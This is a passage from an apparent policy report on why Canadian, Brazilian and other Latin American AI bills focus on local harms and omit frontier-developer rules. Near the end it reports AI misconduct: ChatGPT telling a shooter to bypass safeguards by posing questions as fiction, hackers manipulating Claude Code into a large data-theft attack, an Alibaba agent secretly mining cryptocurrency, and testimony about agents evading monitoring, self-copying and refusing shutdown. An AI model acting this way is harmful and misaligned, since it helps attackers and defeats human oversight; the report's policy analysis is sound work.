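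Canada introduced C-34, with duties and fines for American chatbots and social media services, three weeks before the July review. This timing counts against the idea that fear of Washington governs its AI policy, because a government afraid to regulate American AI companies at all would probably not have introduced the bill then.

### Industry's influence on AIDA and Bill 2338

Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, used public records to count whom the Trudeau government consulted on Bill C-27. According to BetaKit, he found 216 businesses and industry groups, 28 academic bodies and nine civil society groups. Businesses, including OpenAI and Cohere, made up 85 percent of the total.

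The count shows who had access, but not what they asked for or got. If they influenced how far AIDA reached developers, the exemption for research and development in the November 2023 amendments is the most plausible sign of it. Developers would presumably have welcomed the exemption, but the same amendments gave companies such as OpenAI and Cohere new duties to meet before release.

On 28 November 2024 Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of Brazil's AI bill, removed workers' right to take part in assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, as well as safeguards against mass layoffs. Zanatta and Rielli say he did so at the request of the National Confederation of Industry (CNI). Businesses in several sectors also wanted their existing regulators to enforce the law instead of one powerful new agency, and the Senate agreed. When Gomes presented the final report, he emphasised the support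 of the banking federation, the health industry's confederation, São Paulo's industrial federation and a coalition of digital rights groups.

Most of these organisations represent companies that use AI. The changes they won eased the deployment rules for employers, banks and hospitals, and had little to do with how an American laboratory trains or tests a model. Gomes also refused some requests, including two amendments from Senator Marcos Rogério that would have deleted the bill's copyright section and its remaining provisions on work.

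### Canada's divided advisers

Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada's AI task force is split* that members of the task force Solomon appointed to advise on the national AI strategy disagreed about whether Canada needed any new rules. Benjamin Bergen, then head of a lobby group for growing technology firms, argued that it was too late for Canadian rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate uses that had not yet appeared. Daniel Debow, who chairs the business-oriented policy group Build Canada, wanted the government to apply existing laws instead of adding new regulation.

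Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, also preferred existing laws. She proposed a new unit to help each department write rules for its own sector, and a list of AI risks limited to observable, measurable ones that cause material harm. Her examples included defamation, copyright violation and encouraging self-harm. Such a list would probably leave out loss of control, which nobody can measure because it has not happened, but it might include weapons uplift, which evaluators can measure in trials.

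Shelly Bruce, a former chief of Canada's signals intelligence agency, made the proposal closest to a frontier rule. She recommended minimum security terms for companies that run large or widely used models, with independent assessments and mandatory reporting of critical incidents and near-misses. The government had her proposal months before it published its strategy in June 2026, but C-34 and C-36, introduced that month, do not include it. Industry members of the task force got most of what they wanted on this point. However, their memos don't show that they changed the government's mind, and Solomon had spoken against over-regulation before he appointed them.

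Critics of the process accused it of favouring industry. Their open letter of October 2025, signed by civil liberties groups and dozens of academics, raised concerns about labour rights, racism, violence against women and mass surveillance. With more influence, these critics might well have secured stricter deployment rules, but not necessarily a rule for frontier developers.

### Aidan Gomez and the Silicon Valley companies

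In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said companies should coordinate to slow AI development and asked the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that the companies could work together on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same month with the call to slow down.

On a panel with Solomon in Montreal, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called the antitrust request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of "trying to pull up the ladder behind them", The Canadian Press reported. He wanted more parties involved and an approach based on the technology that exists now and can be foreseen in the near future. He also said that numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction are misleading because they express only a gut feeling.

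Gomez reasonably argues that large companies can use safety rules to their advantage, because they can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals. A high compute threshold would reduce that danger by exempting smaller rivals, probably including Cohere for now.

His position complicates the claim that American developers kept frontier rules out of Canadian law. By late 2026 the best-known Canadian opponent of the American companies' safety proposals was a company, and within six weeks the government had agreed to buy shares in it. Still, a company can call for coordination at home while its trade association fights regulation abroad, as the American associations did in Brazil.

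### The copyright duty that Brazil kept

Brazil's Bill 2338 would require companies that train commercial AI systems on protected works to pay the rights holders and publish a summary of the protected material they used. Creators could also refuse permission. *Trump's move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech's interests* (Viana, 2025) reports that CCIA told the US government in October 2024 that the payment duty went far beyond proposals elsewhere, and asked the government to monitor the bill. The Senate passed the bill two months later with the duty intact. *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* (The Rio Times) reports that a coalition including the national software association and agribusiness groups asked Congress either to copy the EU, which allows training unless a creator objects, or to drop the section. The payment duty was still in the bill before the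 Chamber in 2026.

This duty is some evidence against the view that dependence on the United States kept Brazil from regulating frontier developers. It begins when a company trains a model, however the model is later used, so in that respect it is more like a rule for developers than a rule for deployments. It would also cost the American companies much more than a safety report would.

How much more depends on whether companies can avoid the duty by training their models outside Brazil, and the bill's critics disagree about this. The Brazilian coalition warns that companies will train abroad and sell the finished products in Brazil, which makes sense only if training abroad avoids the duty. The Consumer Technology Association fears a burden on American companies that already train outside Brazil. If the coalition is right, the duty would fall mostly on the few companies that train models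 in Brazil rather than on American developers.

The copyright duty also had allies that a frontier rule lacked. Well-known Brazilian musicians and actors campaigned for it, while nobody of comparable fame campaigned for tests of weapons uplift. American interests were also divided. IIPA (2026), an alliance of American copyright industries, wants Brazil's AI legislation to meet international standards for protecting intellectual property. USTR supports AI laws that respect copyright, though it favours voluntary licensing, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report* (2026). So Brazil's senators were willing to defy American technology companies when voters and artists at home gave them a reason.

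### Whether the dates fit

Pressure that began in 2025 can't explain texts written in 2022. Canada introduced AIDA and the Brazilian jurists finished their draft more than two years before Vance's speech. Chile's government bill and the Brazilian Senate's vote on Bill 2338 also came before Trump returned to office. In October 2023 the US government ordered frontier developers to report on their largest training runs, so it could hardly have objected if Canada had added a similar duty to AIDA the following month.

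The pressure also did not stop later texts. Colombia's ministries filed their European-style bill in July 2025, and Peru completed its regulation that September, both after Vance had warned governments against such laws.

American pressure better explains what governments did not do after January 2025. Carney's government had a finished set of AIDA amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems, and chose not to bring them back. The Kast government in Chile wants to replace its predecessor's bill with one that borrows from the United States, though it may be acting more from conviction than from fear.

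### The search for a deleted frontier clause

Drafters are not known to have removed any rule on loss of control, weapons uplift or capability thresholds because a company or government asked them to. Evidence that they had would make this view much stronger. The closest case is from December 2024, when Bill 2338 lost a duty requiring developers of generative AI to deal with foreseeable risks before release. Zanatta and Rielli say that CNI asked for the cuts to worker protections, but they name nobody who asked for this deletion.

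The other changes made that week suggest why the duty was deleted. Gomes also removed risks to information integrity and free expression from the criteria for naming new high-risk uses, citing freedom of expression, and added an article reserving rules on online content for a separate law. The deleted duty also covered information integrity and free expression, so it was probably removed because of the dispute over online speech. The deletion also removed its broader requirement to assess risks.

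A request to narrow the bills could still turn up in the briefs that companies sent to Canada's Commons committee, in the Brazilian Senate's reports on hundreds of amendments, or in the Chilean, Colombian and Peruvian files. Officials might also have omitted a clause without being asked because they expected trouble from Washington, and that would leave little trace. But the same could be true of almost any rule a government never wrote, so the possibility adds little support for this view without a memo or a witness.

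## The view that legislators chose to protect rights and address local harms

Many people who worked on the bills wanted laws for people whom AI systems already harm, such as a driver whom an app dismisses without giving a reason. They would reject the earlier explanations that haste, weak institutions or foreign pressure kept frontier rules out of the bills. The bill that Brazil's Senate passed largely reflects their aim.

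This view best explains what the bills contain. It doesn't explain as well why they leave out requirements for frontier developers, because a legislator can care about unfair dismissals and also want developers to test whether their models could help people build weapons.

### Starting from people already harmed

Brazil's digital-rights groups took part from the beginning. In June 2022 the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a coalition of 51 civil society and academic organisations, sent its proposals to the Senate's commission of jurists. A year later, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) called for transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards. It warned that AI would otherwise deepen structural discrimination and "racist and colonial perspectives".

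The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups later based their proposals on violations of rights "already perpetrated against marginalised populations in Brazil". They wanted a longer list of high-risk systems and changes to the rules on police use of facial recognition. They also objected to the draft's "surprisingly permissive" treatment of autonomous weapons, so their concerns went beyond discrimination.

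Data Privacy Brasil (2025) says its mission includes the "unconditional defence" of fundamental rights, which it considers compatible with support for research and innovation. Zanatta and Rielli wrote their analysis of the bill for the organisation, which has since opened a library of documented AI harms, nearly 30 percent of which directly affect people's psychological and social well-being. Such a library is a good guide to present problems, but it can't include a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out.

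Two Colombian universities have run a working group on AI regulation since October 2023, with more than 500 participants. *Intervención ciudadana colectiva* (Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia, 2026) presents the participants' proposals on Bill 043 to Congress, including a consumer's right to an explanation and human review of automated decisions. One professor proposed a "risk by rights" model, in which officials would judge a system by its effects on equity, transparency and human dignity instead of its potential for damage. If officials applied this literally, an AI system that helped everyone equally to make a weapon might rate well on equity, though probably not on dignity.

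Canadian critics make a similar case about chatbots. In *Chatbots and Canada's AI Governance Gap*, Hayes and Linley-Mota (2026) write that letting AI systems prey on vulnerable people "is a policy choice". They cite documented cases of chatbots giving harmful guidance on self-harm and eating disorders. They also draw on a project in which Canadians aged 17 to 23 identified emotional dependence, effects on thinking and harmful content as risks. The participants wanted controls over how intensely a chatbot responds, ways to delete their data and an independent regulator.

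The Brazilian coalition and Hayes and Linley-Mota also support rules for developers. The coalition wanted responsibility to begin at the design stage, and Hayes and Linley-Mota want companies to meet safety standards before they release a chatbot. But under both proposals, developers would look mainly for the kinds of harm that people have already suffered.

### A law that begins with an affected person

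The preference for present harms also comes partly from legal training. Constitutional rights, data protection statutes and anti-discrimination law usually give a claim to a person who has been wronged. A lawyer in this tradition looks for the person, the decision that affected them, the right it infringed and a remedy.

Brazil's constitution has long allowed people to go to court to see and correct the data that public bodies hold about them. Its 2018 data protection law lets them request a review of decisions made entirely by computer. In February 2022, weeks before the jurists first met, Congress added data protection to the constitution's fundamental rights. Several of the jurists were data protection specialists, including Laura Schertel Mendes, Bruno Bioni and Danilo Doneda, all listed by the Senado Federal as members of the commission. Its chair credited Doneda with helping to draft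 the 2018 law, according to a Senado Federal transcript.

Bill 2338 follows the same pattern. As Zanatta and Rielli explain, it gives everyone affected by an AI system rights to information, privacy and freedom from discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. The bill defines indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts some people at an unjustified disadvantage. Its main safety document, the algorithmic impact assessment, analyzes effects on fundamental rights.

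Senator Esperidião Amin's proposed amendment, *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, would have tied the law even more closely to injured people by defining "affected" people as those who suffer serious harm as a direct result of an AI system.

If a bank in Recife uses AI to refuse a woman a loan, Bill 2338 lets her learn that the bank used AI, ask why it refused her, dispute the answer and have a person review the case. These rights make sense in that order because the bank has made a decision about her and there is still time to reverse it.

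This sequence does not work for weapons uplift. Before release, the model has made no decision about any particular person, and nobody knows who might die in an attack, so a future victim has nothing to contest. After an attack, human review is useless, and a claimant would have to prove that the attacker relied on the model rather than a textbook. The sequence does not fit loss of control either, because an AI system that copies itself to another computer may not have made a decision about any person.

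AIDA also focused on individuals, but it gave them fewer rights. Its main concerns were harm to individuals and "biased output", meaning output that treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. AIDA took this idea of harm from rights law, but it left enforcement to the government and did not give the person affected the usual right to complain or sue. The 2023 amendments kept both concerns when they extended the act to general-purpose systems.

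### What Brazilian senators talked about

The Brazilian Senate's AI committee approved Bill 2338 on 5 December 2024. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records what senators said at the vote.

Humberto Costa talked about app workers who lose their jobs without knowing why, and about an algorithm that might hire only white people. He wanted a right to human review at work. A deepfake had used Zenaide Maia's face and voice to ask mayors for something, and some believed it. She also mentioned fake medical advice attributed to Drauzio Varella, a well-known doctor, which she said could kill people. Randolfe Rodrigues called AI a "demon" that the law should control, then talked about manipulation, lies and deepfakes rather than loss of control.

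Copyright also came up repeatedly. Rodrigues listed famous musicians and actors who supported the bill, and defended their claim to payment as a constitutional right. Two days earlier, the Senate's human rights committee had held its own hearing on AI, according to Senado Federal's *51ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão Permanente de Direitos Humanos e Legislação Participativa* (2024).

Supporters of workers and children relied on the constitution too. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) cited its promise to workers of "protection in the face of automation" to criticise the weakened labour provisions. The organisation still supported the text as a balance between innovation and rights. Instituto Alana's *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024) argued from the constitutional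 rule that children's rights have "absolute priority". The final text bans systems for producing child sexual abuse material. But Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, rejected a proposal to treat large-scale distribution of online content to minors as high-risk, partly because the bill's bans already protected minors.

Elections were a more divisive subject. Gomes's June 2024 report had warned that realistic fake videos could affect elections. By December he had removed risks to the democratic process from the criteria for adding high-risk uses, as part of the wider retreat from regulating online speech.

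The same priorities appear in a newer bill. On 23 June 2026, while Bill 2338 was stuck, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text on the rights of AI consumers that merges three bills, the oldest from 2024. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI and explain in plain language what its algorithms are for. Consumers could ask how a system reached a credit decision or medical diagnosis, appeal the result and get a human review. The text also bans discriminatory systems and provides for audits to detect them.

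The bill would let consumers ask companies to delete their personal data, except credit records, from databases used to train or run AI systems. This could be expensive for a frontier developer if regulators interpreted it to require retraining. But the right protects the people whose data the company used, regardless of what the finished model can do.

### Tumbler Ridge and the chatbot rules

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations with ChatGPT several times in June 2025. The company banned her account but did not contact the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*.

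The centre, based at McGill University, also noted that in January people used xAI's Grok chatbot to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. In both cases, it argued, American companies made the safety decisions alone and no Canadian regulator could question them. It wanted Ottawa to include consumer chatbots in a revised online harms bill, with mandatory risk assessments, published plans to reduce the risks and design standards for children. It warned that relying first on reporting would raise privacy and constitutional problems without changing how companies design chatbots.

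Hayes and Linley-Mota point out that Canada's earlier online harms bill, C-63, explicitly excluded chatbots. C-34 included them four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The government was already worried about chatbots and young people's mental health, so the shooting was probably not the only reason. Still, the duty to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill someone closely matches what people wished ChatGPT had done.

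In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed a classroom shooting with the attacker and told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) describes the response. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, wanted the Criminal Code changed so that AI companies could be held accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thought existing offences and C-34 would be enough. Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but did not make clear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill.

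The case makes it harder to separate local harms from frontier risks. OpenAI is a frontier developer, and evaluators try to imitate users who talk a model out of its safeguards. If a user can mislead a model about a shooting, its developer should worry that the same trick might work for a biological weapon. C-34 covers part of this problem through its rules on violent content. But legislators who start from the shooting will naturally think about a troubled person and a chatbot, while an evaluator's report might lead them to ask what else the model could tell a more capable attacker.

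Federal ministers have mostly kept to the first view. Speaking about the "frontier of AI" in November, one described "Canadian safety and the safety of our kids", along with privacy and data, as the top priority (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). The shooting also came up that month in an argument over voluntary standards for the AI industry. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes a remark that anyone who wanted to know how well such standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge".

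### Whether anyone refused a frontier rule

Legislators who talk about deepfakes and worker dismissals may never have considered rules for frontier developers, so their focus on these harms does not show that they decided against such rules. Good evidence of a deliberate choice would be that legislators received a proposal on loss of control, AI help with making weapons, capability thresholds or tests for dangerous abilities, and rejected it, saying that the law should put rights or present harms first.

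The Brazilian Senate provides useful evidence of legislators' reasons, because senators proposed 198 amendments to Bill 2338 in committee and Gomes explained many of his decisions. The table lists the decisions closest to frontier regulation, including one on an amendment to an older bill that the committee considered at the same time.

| Proposal | Gomes's decision | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the bill with a text that includes a chapter on protecting the human species and personal data | Accepted its principles only | Preferred Bill 2338's detailed rules |
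| Make AI systems always auxiliary to human decisions | Rejected | Some systems must act without supervision or faster than people can |
| Extend Article 30's duties to generative AI | Accepted | None recorded |
| Limit the duties for general-purpose and generative AI | Rejected | The duties already applied only to systems with systemic risk |
| Regulate "interactive AI" | Postponed, with periodic reviews of the law | Complex and changing quickly |
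| Delete the pre-release duty for generative AI | Accepted | Freedom of expression |

The chapter on the human species came from Marcos Pontes, a senator and former astronaut. *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), a June report to the committee, summarises it as a single article of principles, so it probably contained no duty to test models. The chapter was also part of a proposal for lighter regulation. According to a Senado Federal transcript, a senator who described the amendment at another session, apparently Pontes himself, wanted a lean text that would not hinder AI.

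Senator Pontes wanted regulators to manage AI risks as civil aviation does, by imagining scenarios and estimating their likelihood and impact. This approach doesn't need an identified victim, just as an aviation authority can ground an aircraft over a cracked part before anyone gets hurt. Gomes kept what he called the "rights-based approach" of Bill 2338, along with its own system of risk classes. This was the closest the Senate came to choosing between the two traditions. But Pontes's text was not a frontier bill, and accepting it might well have left developers with fewer duties.

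Senator Styvenson Valentim proposed the rejected rule on human decisions, which sounds like a protection against loss of control. Gomes objected that it would cover digital cameras and electrical safety equipment, which have to act without human approval. The objection was reasonable because the clause did not distinguish a camera from a frontier model, but it was unrelated to whether present harms should come first.

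Gomes was willing to regulate general-purpose models as well as their uses. In his June report, he explained that he had added rules for general-purpose systems to bring the bill closer to international practice. He later rejected four amendments that would have limited the duties of these systems' developers, and accepted one from Senator Alessandro Vieira that widened them.

The deletion of the pre-release duty is the clearest case of a rights argument removing a rule for developers. Gomes cited free expression and linked the deletion to Senator Marcos Rogério's amendment on information integrity. That amendment, Senado Federal's *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed leaving online content to a separate law and relied on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Gomes was therefore protecting a right, but not in the way the digital-rights groups wanted.

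None of these decisions was a refusal to regulate AI help with making weapons, set a capability threshold or require tests for dangerous abilities. Amendment numbers had reached at least 244 by the day of the plenary vote, according to Senado Federal, so a later amendment could still have addressed frontier risks. The Commons committee's records on AIDA are the place to check for a similar refusal in Canada.

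Some AI ethics researchers argue that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms. If a minister or rapporteur had given that reason for rejecting a frontier rule, it would strongly support the view that legislators chose to focus on rights and local harms. But the Brazilian and Canadian case for addressing present harms doesn't depend on that argument. A group can put facial recognition first because police wrongly arrested some of its clients, without having any opinion about extinction.

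One participant's comments in the Colombian working group offer some evidence that the two concerns can go together. In listing ten gaps in Bill 043, she wanted public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems. She also criticised the bill for lacking duties for general-purpose models and adversarial testing for high-risk systems. The group recorded these as her individual views, so they don't show that most participants agreed.

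### Life and security are rights too

A rights tradition could support rules for frontier developers. Section 7 of the Canadian Charter protects life, liberty and security of the person, and Brazil's constitution offers similar protections. A model that helped someone cause an epidemic would threaten these rights far more seriously than most unfair automated decisions do, but it is difficult to act on the rights before anybody has been harmed.

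Brazilian law already has ways to do this. Prosecutors and associations can bring public civil actions to protect interests shared by people who can't be individually identified, such as everyone who breathes the air near a factory. The constitution also requires the state to control techniques and substances that pose a risk to life or the environment. Under the biosafety law of 2005, a laboratory needs a certificate before it works with genetically modified organisms. That duty applies from the research stage, before there is a product or a victim, much as a rule for AI developers applies from training.

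A frontier rule would be unusual in this tradition because there is no identifiable victim, but it would not be impossible. Lack of information may be the bigger problem. A prosecutor who wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model would need evidence of what it could do, and usually only the developer would have that evidence unless the law required the developer to report it.

Rights lawyers could already try to use one ban in Bill 2338, which prohibits systems that induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health or safety. Zanatta and Rielli give the example of an app that helps young people make harmful chemicals at home, which is quite close to weapons uplift. But the ban fits an app designed for that purpose much better than a general-purpose model that answers a determined user's questions. It also doesn't require the developer to find out in advance whether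 its model could give such help.

Defenders of the present bills can reply that legislators have limited time and should deal first with harms they can document, and that a regulator busy with distant catastrophes may neglect workers dismissed by an algorithm. These are good reasons to put protections for workers first, but weaker reasons to leave out frontier rules altogether. Bill 2338 already covers copyright, research funding and the energy use of data centres in its more than 70 articles, and a duty to test whether models help people make weapons might have added only one more.

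## Whether frontier risks belong in international agreements or in national law

In the autumn of 2026 Canada signed two international statements about frontier models. Together they cover weapons uplift, loss of control, capability thresholds and model evaluation, which Canada's own bills mostly leave out. So by late 2026, at least, the gap can't be due to ignorance of these subjects. Ministers may think that these risks belong in agreements between governments, and that national law should deal with what happens to Canadians when they use AI.

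The view that frontier risks belong in international agreements may explain the bills, depending on the dates and what ministers said. Whether it is good advice depends on how much a country without leading laboratories could achieve with its own rule for developers.

### The two statements Canada signed

The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. Mark Carney signed it, as did the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 19 other countries, including Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

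The signatories called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They did not say who would require the testing, and none of them promised to legislate. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they did not say what the thresholds should be.

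The Paris Call of 9 November, which French President Emmanuel Macron organised, is more specific. Its text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the risks of growing autonomy and loss of control. Companies that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. AIDA's amendments and the Brazilian and Chilean bills exempt most of that early stage.

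| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission on the first list | Six on the first list, nine on a list of 10 November |
| Latin American governments | None on the first list | None on either list |
| Companies | None | Ten on the first list, nine on the later one |
| Model evaluation | Testing before release and independent evaluation | Common framework for evaluation; published results where not sensitive |
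| Capability threshold | States would meet when a model crosses one; no level given | None |
| Weapons uplift | Not named | Named |
| Loss of control | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Named, with a promise of shutdown mechanisms |

The first list of Paris signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes Cohere, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

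Carney raised the subject again on 18 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) lists biohazards among the dangers he cited. He had met Chinese President Xi Jinping the day before. Canada reported that the two had agreed to cooperate more closely, but it gave no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

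### Carney's technology stability board and other Canadian projects

In September Carney suggested a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, then discussed it with his G7 counterparts and said the body would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

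Carney knows the model well because he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 governments set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for risks that could spread between countries and to coordinate rules for banks and markets. Its recommendations are not legally binding. Canadian banks follow them because Canada's banking supervisor writes them into its requirements and can act against banks that don't comply.

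A technology board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would need a national authority in each member country with power over frontier developers. None of Canada's bills creates one. Solomon's version also goes further than the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't examine individual banks. To test models before release, the board would need access from the companies that control them, which are mostly American. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. When a reporter asked Solomon the next day whether Canada was leading the international effort, he talked about domestic policy instead.

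Canada's partnership with the United Kingdom is smaller but more practical. Under the agreement of 13 October, the two countries' AI safety institutes will regularly share findings on frontier capabilities, new risks and testing methods. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that both countries belong to. The institutes can start this work without a new statute, but the agreement gives neither of them the right to demand a model from its developer.

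Canada is also funding research through LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's Montreal non-profit, which is trying to build AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could check what an AI agent proposes to do and block dangerous actions. If the research succeeds, people in every country could benefit. But it wouldn't give Ottawa access to what OpenAI or Google had found in their own tests, and LawZero cannot make other developers use its safeguards.

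### Whether this explains the Canadian bills

The timing suggests that Ottawa did not plan a division of labour when it wrote C-34. The government introduced the bill on 10 June 2026, three months before the Call for Control and before Carney proposed his board. At a hearing on 15 June, the Bloc Québécois MP Gabriel Ste-Marie asked Solomon whether he would introduce a successor to AIDA. Solomon answered by referring to the national strategy and the bills on social media and privacy (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 045*, 2026).

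Ste-Marie then pointed out that the strategy didn't mention an international treaty, although Canada had sponsored a draft UN resolution to that effect in 2024. He also asked why its section on Europe covered markets and suppliers but not common rules. Solomon replied by describing technology alliances, including one with Germany that had helped Cohere merge with the German company Aleph Alpha. His answer suggests that the government had not yet decided to deal with frontier risks through international agreements.

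The division of labour between international agreements and national law looks more like a position Ottawa arrived at in September, when warnings about AI were in the news, than a reason for the form of the bills. It may still explain why the government has not since added a frontier rule to C-34, though no minister seems to have given that reason.

### Brazil, Chile and their neighbours

No Latin American government appears on the first list of signatories to the Call for Control or on either list for the Paris Call, though both texts stayed open to new signatures.

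Brazil and Chile both joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of them. In May 2024 Chile, but not Brazil, also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which describes models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. The same month, Gabriel Boric's government sent Chile's Congress an AI bill with no rule on either subject. The gap between Chile's diplomacy and its legislation in 2024 was therefore as wide as Canada's in 2026.

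At the UN, Brazil has talked mainly about who has power over AI. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained that a few companies in a few countries dominate the technology, and called for intergovernmental rules in which every state has a seat. The BRICS governments argued similarly at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, when they asked for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil may therefore have disliked the Call for Control because a group of mostly European leaders had already drafted it. But South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which are also BRICS members, both signed it, so the group's position didn't rule out signing.

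Regional cooperation has focused on the same concerns as the Brazilian Senate. The SciDev.Net article *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* reports that 20 countries agreed on a plan that includes a new group of experts on disinformation.

The UN has not filled the gap either. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to create a mechanism for AI risks within a year, according to La Nación's *¿Un mecanismo global para frenar los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial?* Espinoza (2026) reports in *¿Puede la ONU regular la inteligencia artificial?* that the General Assembly's September debate on AI ended without new rules, partly because governments wanted different things.

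Latin American governments have left frontier developers out of their bills, but so far they have also stayed out of the international agreements that would cover those developers instead. A division of labour between national law and international agreements is therefore a weak explanation for the bills' focus on deployments.

### The case for dealing with frontier risks internationally

The policy argument is stronger than the historical one. A model that helps someone culture a dangerous virus gives the same help in any country, and an outbreak in one could spread to others. If Peru banned the model, Peruvians would still be exposed to its misuse elsewhere. They would be much safer if the developer fixed the model for all its users, but a rule that applies only in Peru gives the developer little reason to do so.

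David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who led an evaluation team at Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, made a similar point to Canadian MPs in March 2026. He said all the important laboratories are "basically in the States right now, so it's up to them" (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 027*, 2026). When Ste-Marie asked whether national laws could fully work without international coordination, Duvenaud said the MP was exactly right.

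Shared testing would also save a lot of work. The trial of weapons uplift described earlier takes 200 weeks of supervised laboratory time. If Canada, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru each ran it on the same model, they would spend 1,000 weeks and learn little more than they would from one good trial. Five teams, rather than one, would also handle sensitive material about weapons. Some tests would still need repeating, because a model's safeguards can be weaker in Spanish or Portuguese than in English, but those tests take less work than most.

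A country that shares this work can still have its own frontier rule. Its government could require developers to test their models, and could accept an evaluation by the British institute as proof. Sharing the work determines who runs the tests, but a legislature still has to decide whether developers must cooperate.

The Paris Call depends on national law. Its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. They also say that legal frameworks should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, and that whistleblowers need confidential channels and protection from retaliation. Canada has signed, but no Canadian authority has standards for frontier models. Because the standards need only be "recognized", Canada could easily comply by adopting another country's instead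 of writing its own, but it would still need to give somebody the power to apply them.

### What safety advocates told Canadian MPs

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, wants both national law and a treaty. In January 2024, while AIDA was in committee, he told MPs that the bill should cover more than facial recognition and chatbots. His group argued that certain AI capabilities pose an unacceptable risk because they could lead to weapons or to loss of control. These included an AI system evading monitoring, rewriting its own code, copying itself and refusing shutdown, all without a user's instructions or permission.

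This is the clearest known case of Canadian legislators hearing a proposal to put frontier risks in AIDA. The bill died a year later without the proposed ban. The MPs who heard the testimony knew about the omission, but the testimony doesn't show why nobody acted on the warning. A committee can ignore a proposal because it disagrees, because the minister controls the text, or because other clauses take up its time.

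Tessari L'Allié returned to the committee on 9 March 2026 and said that such systems now existed. He told MPs that hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into carrying out most of an attack on Mexican government systems, in which they stole data on more than 100 million people. He also said that an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba had secretly mined cryptocurrency while assigned to an unrelated task. He asked for an immediate moratorium on the latest agents, better monitoring of agents on Canadian networks and plans to contain those that go wrong.

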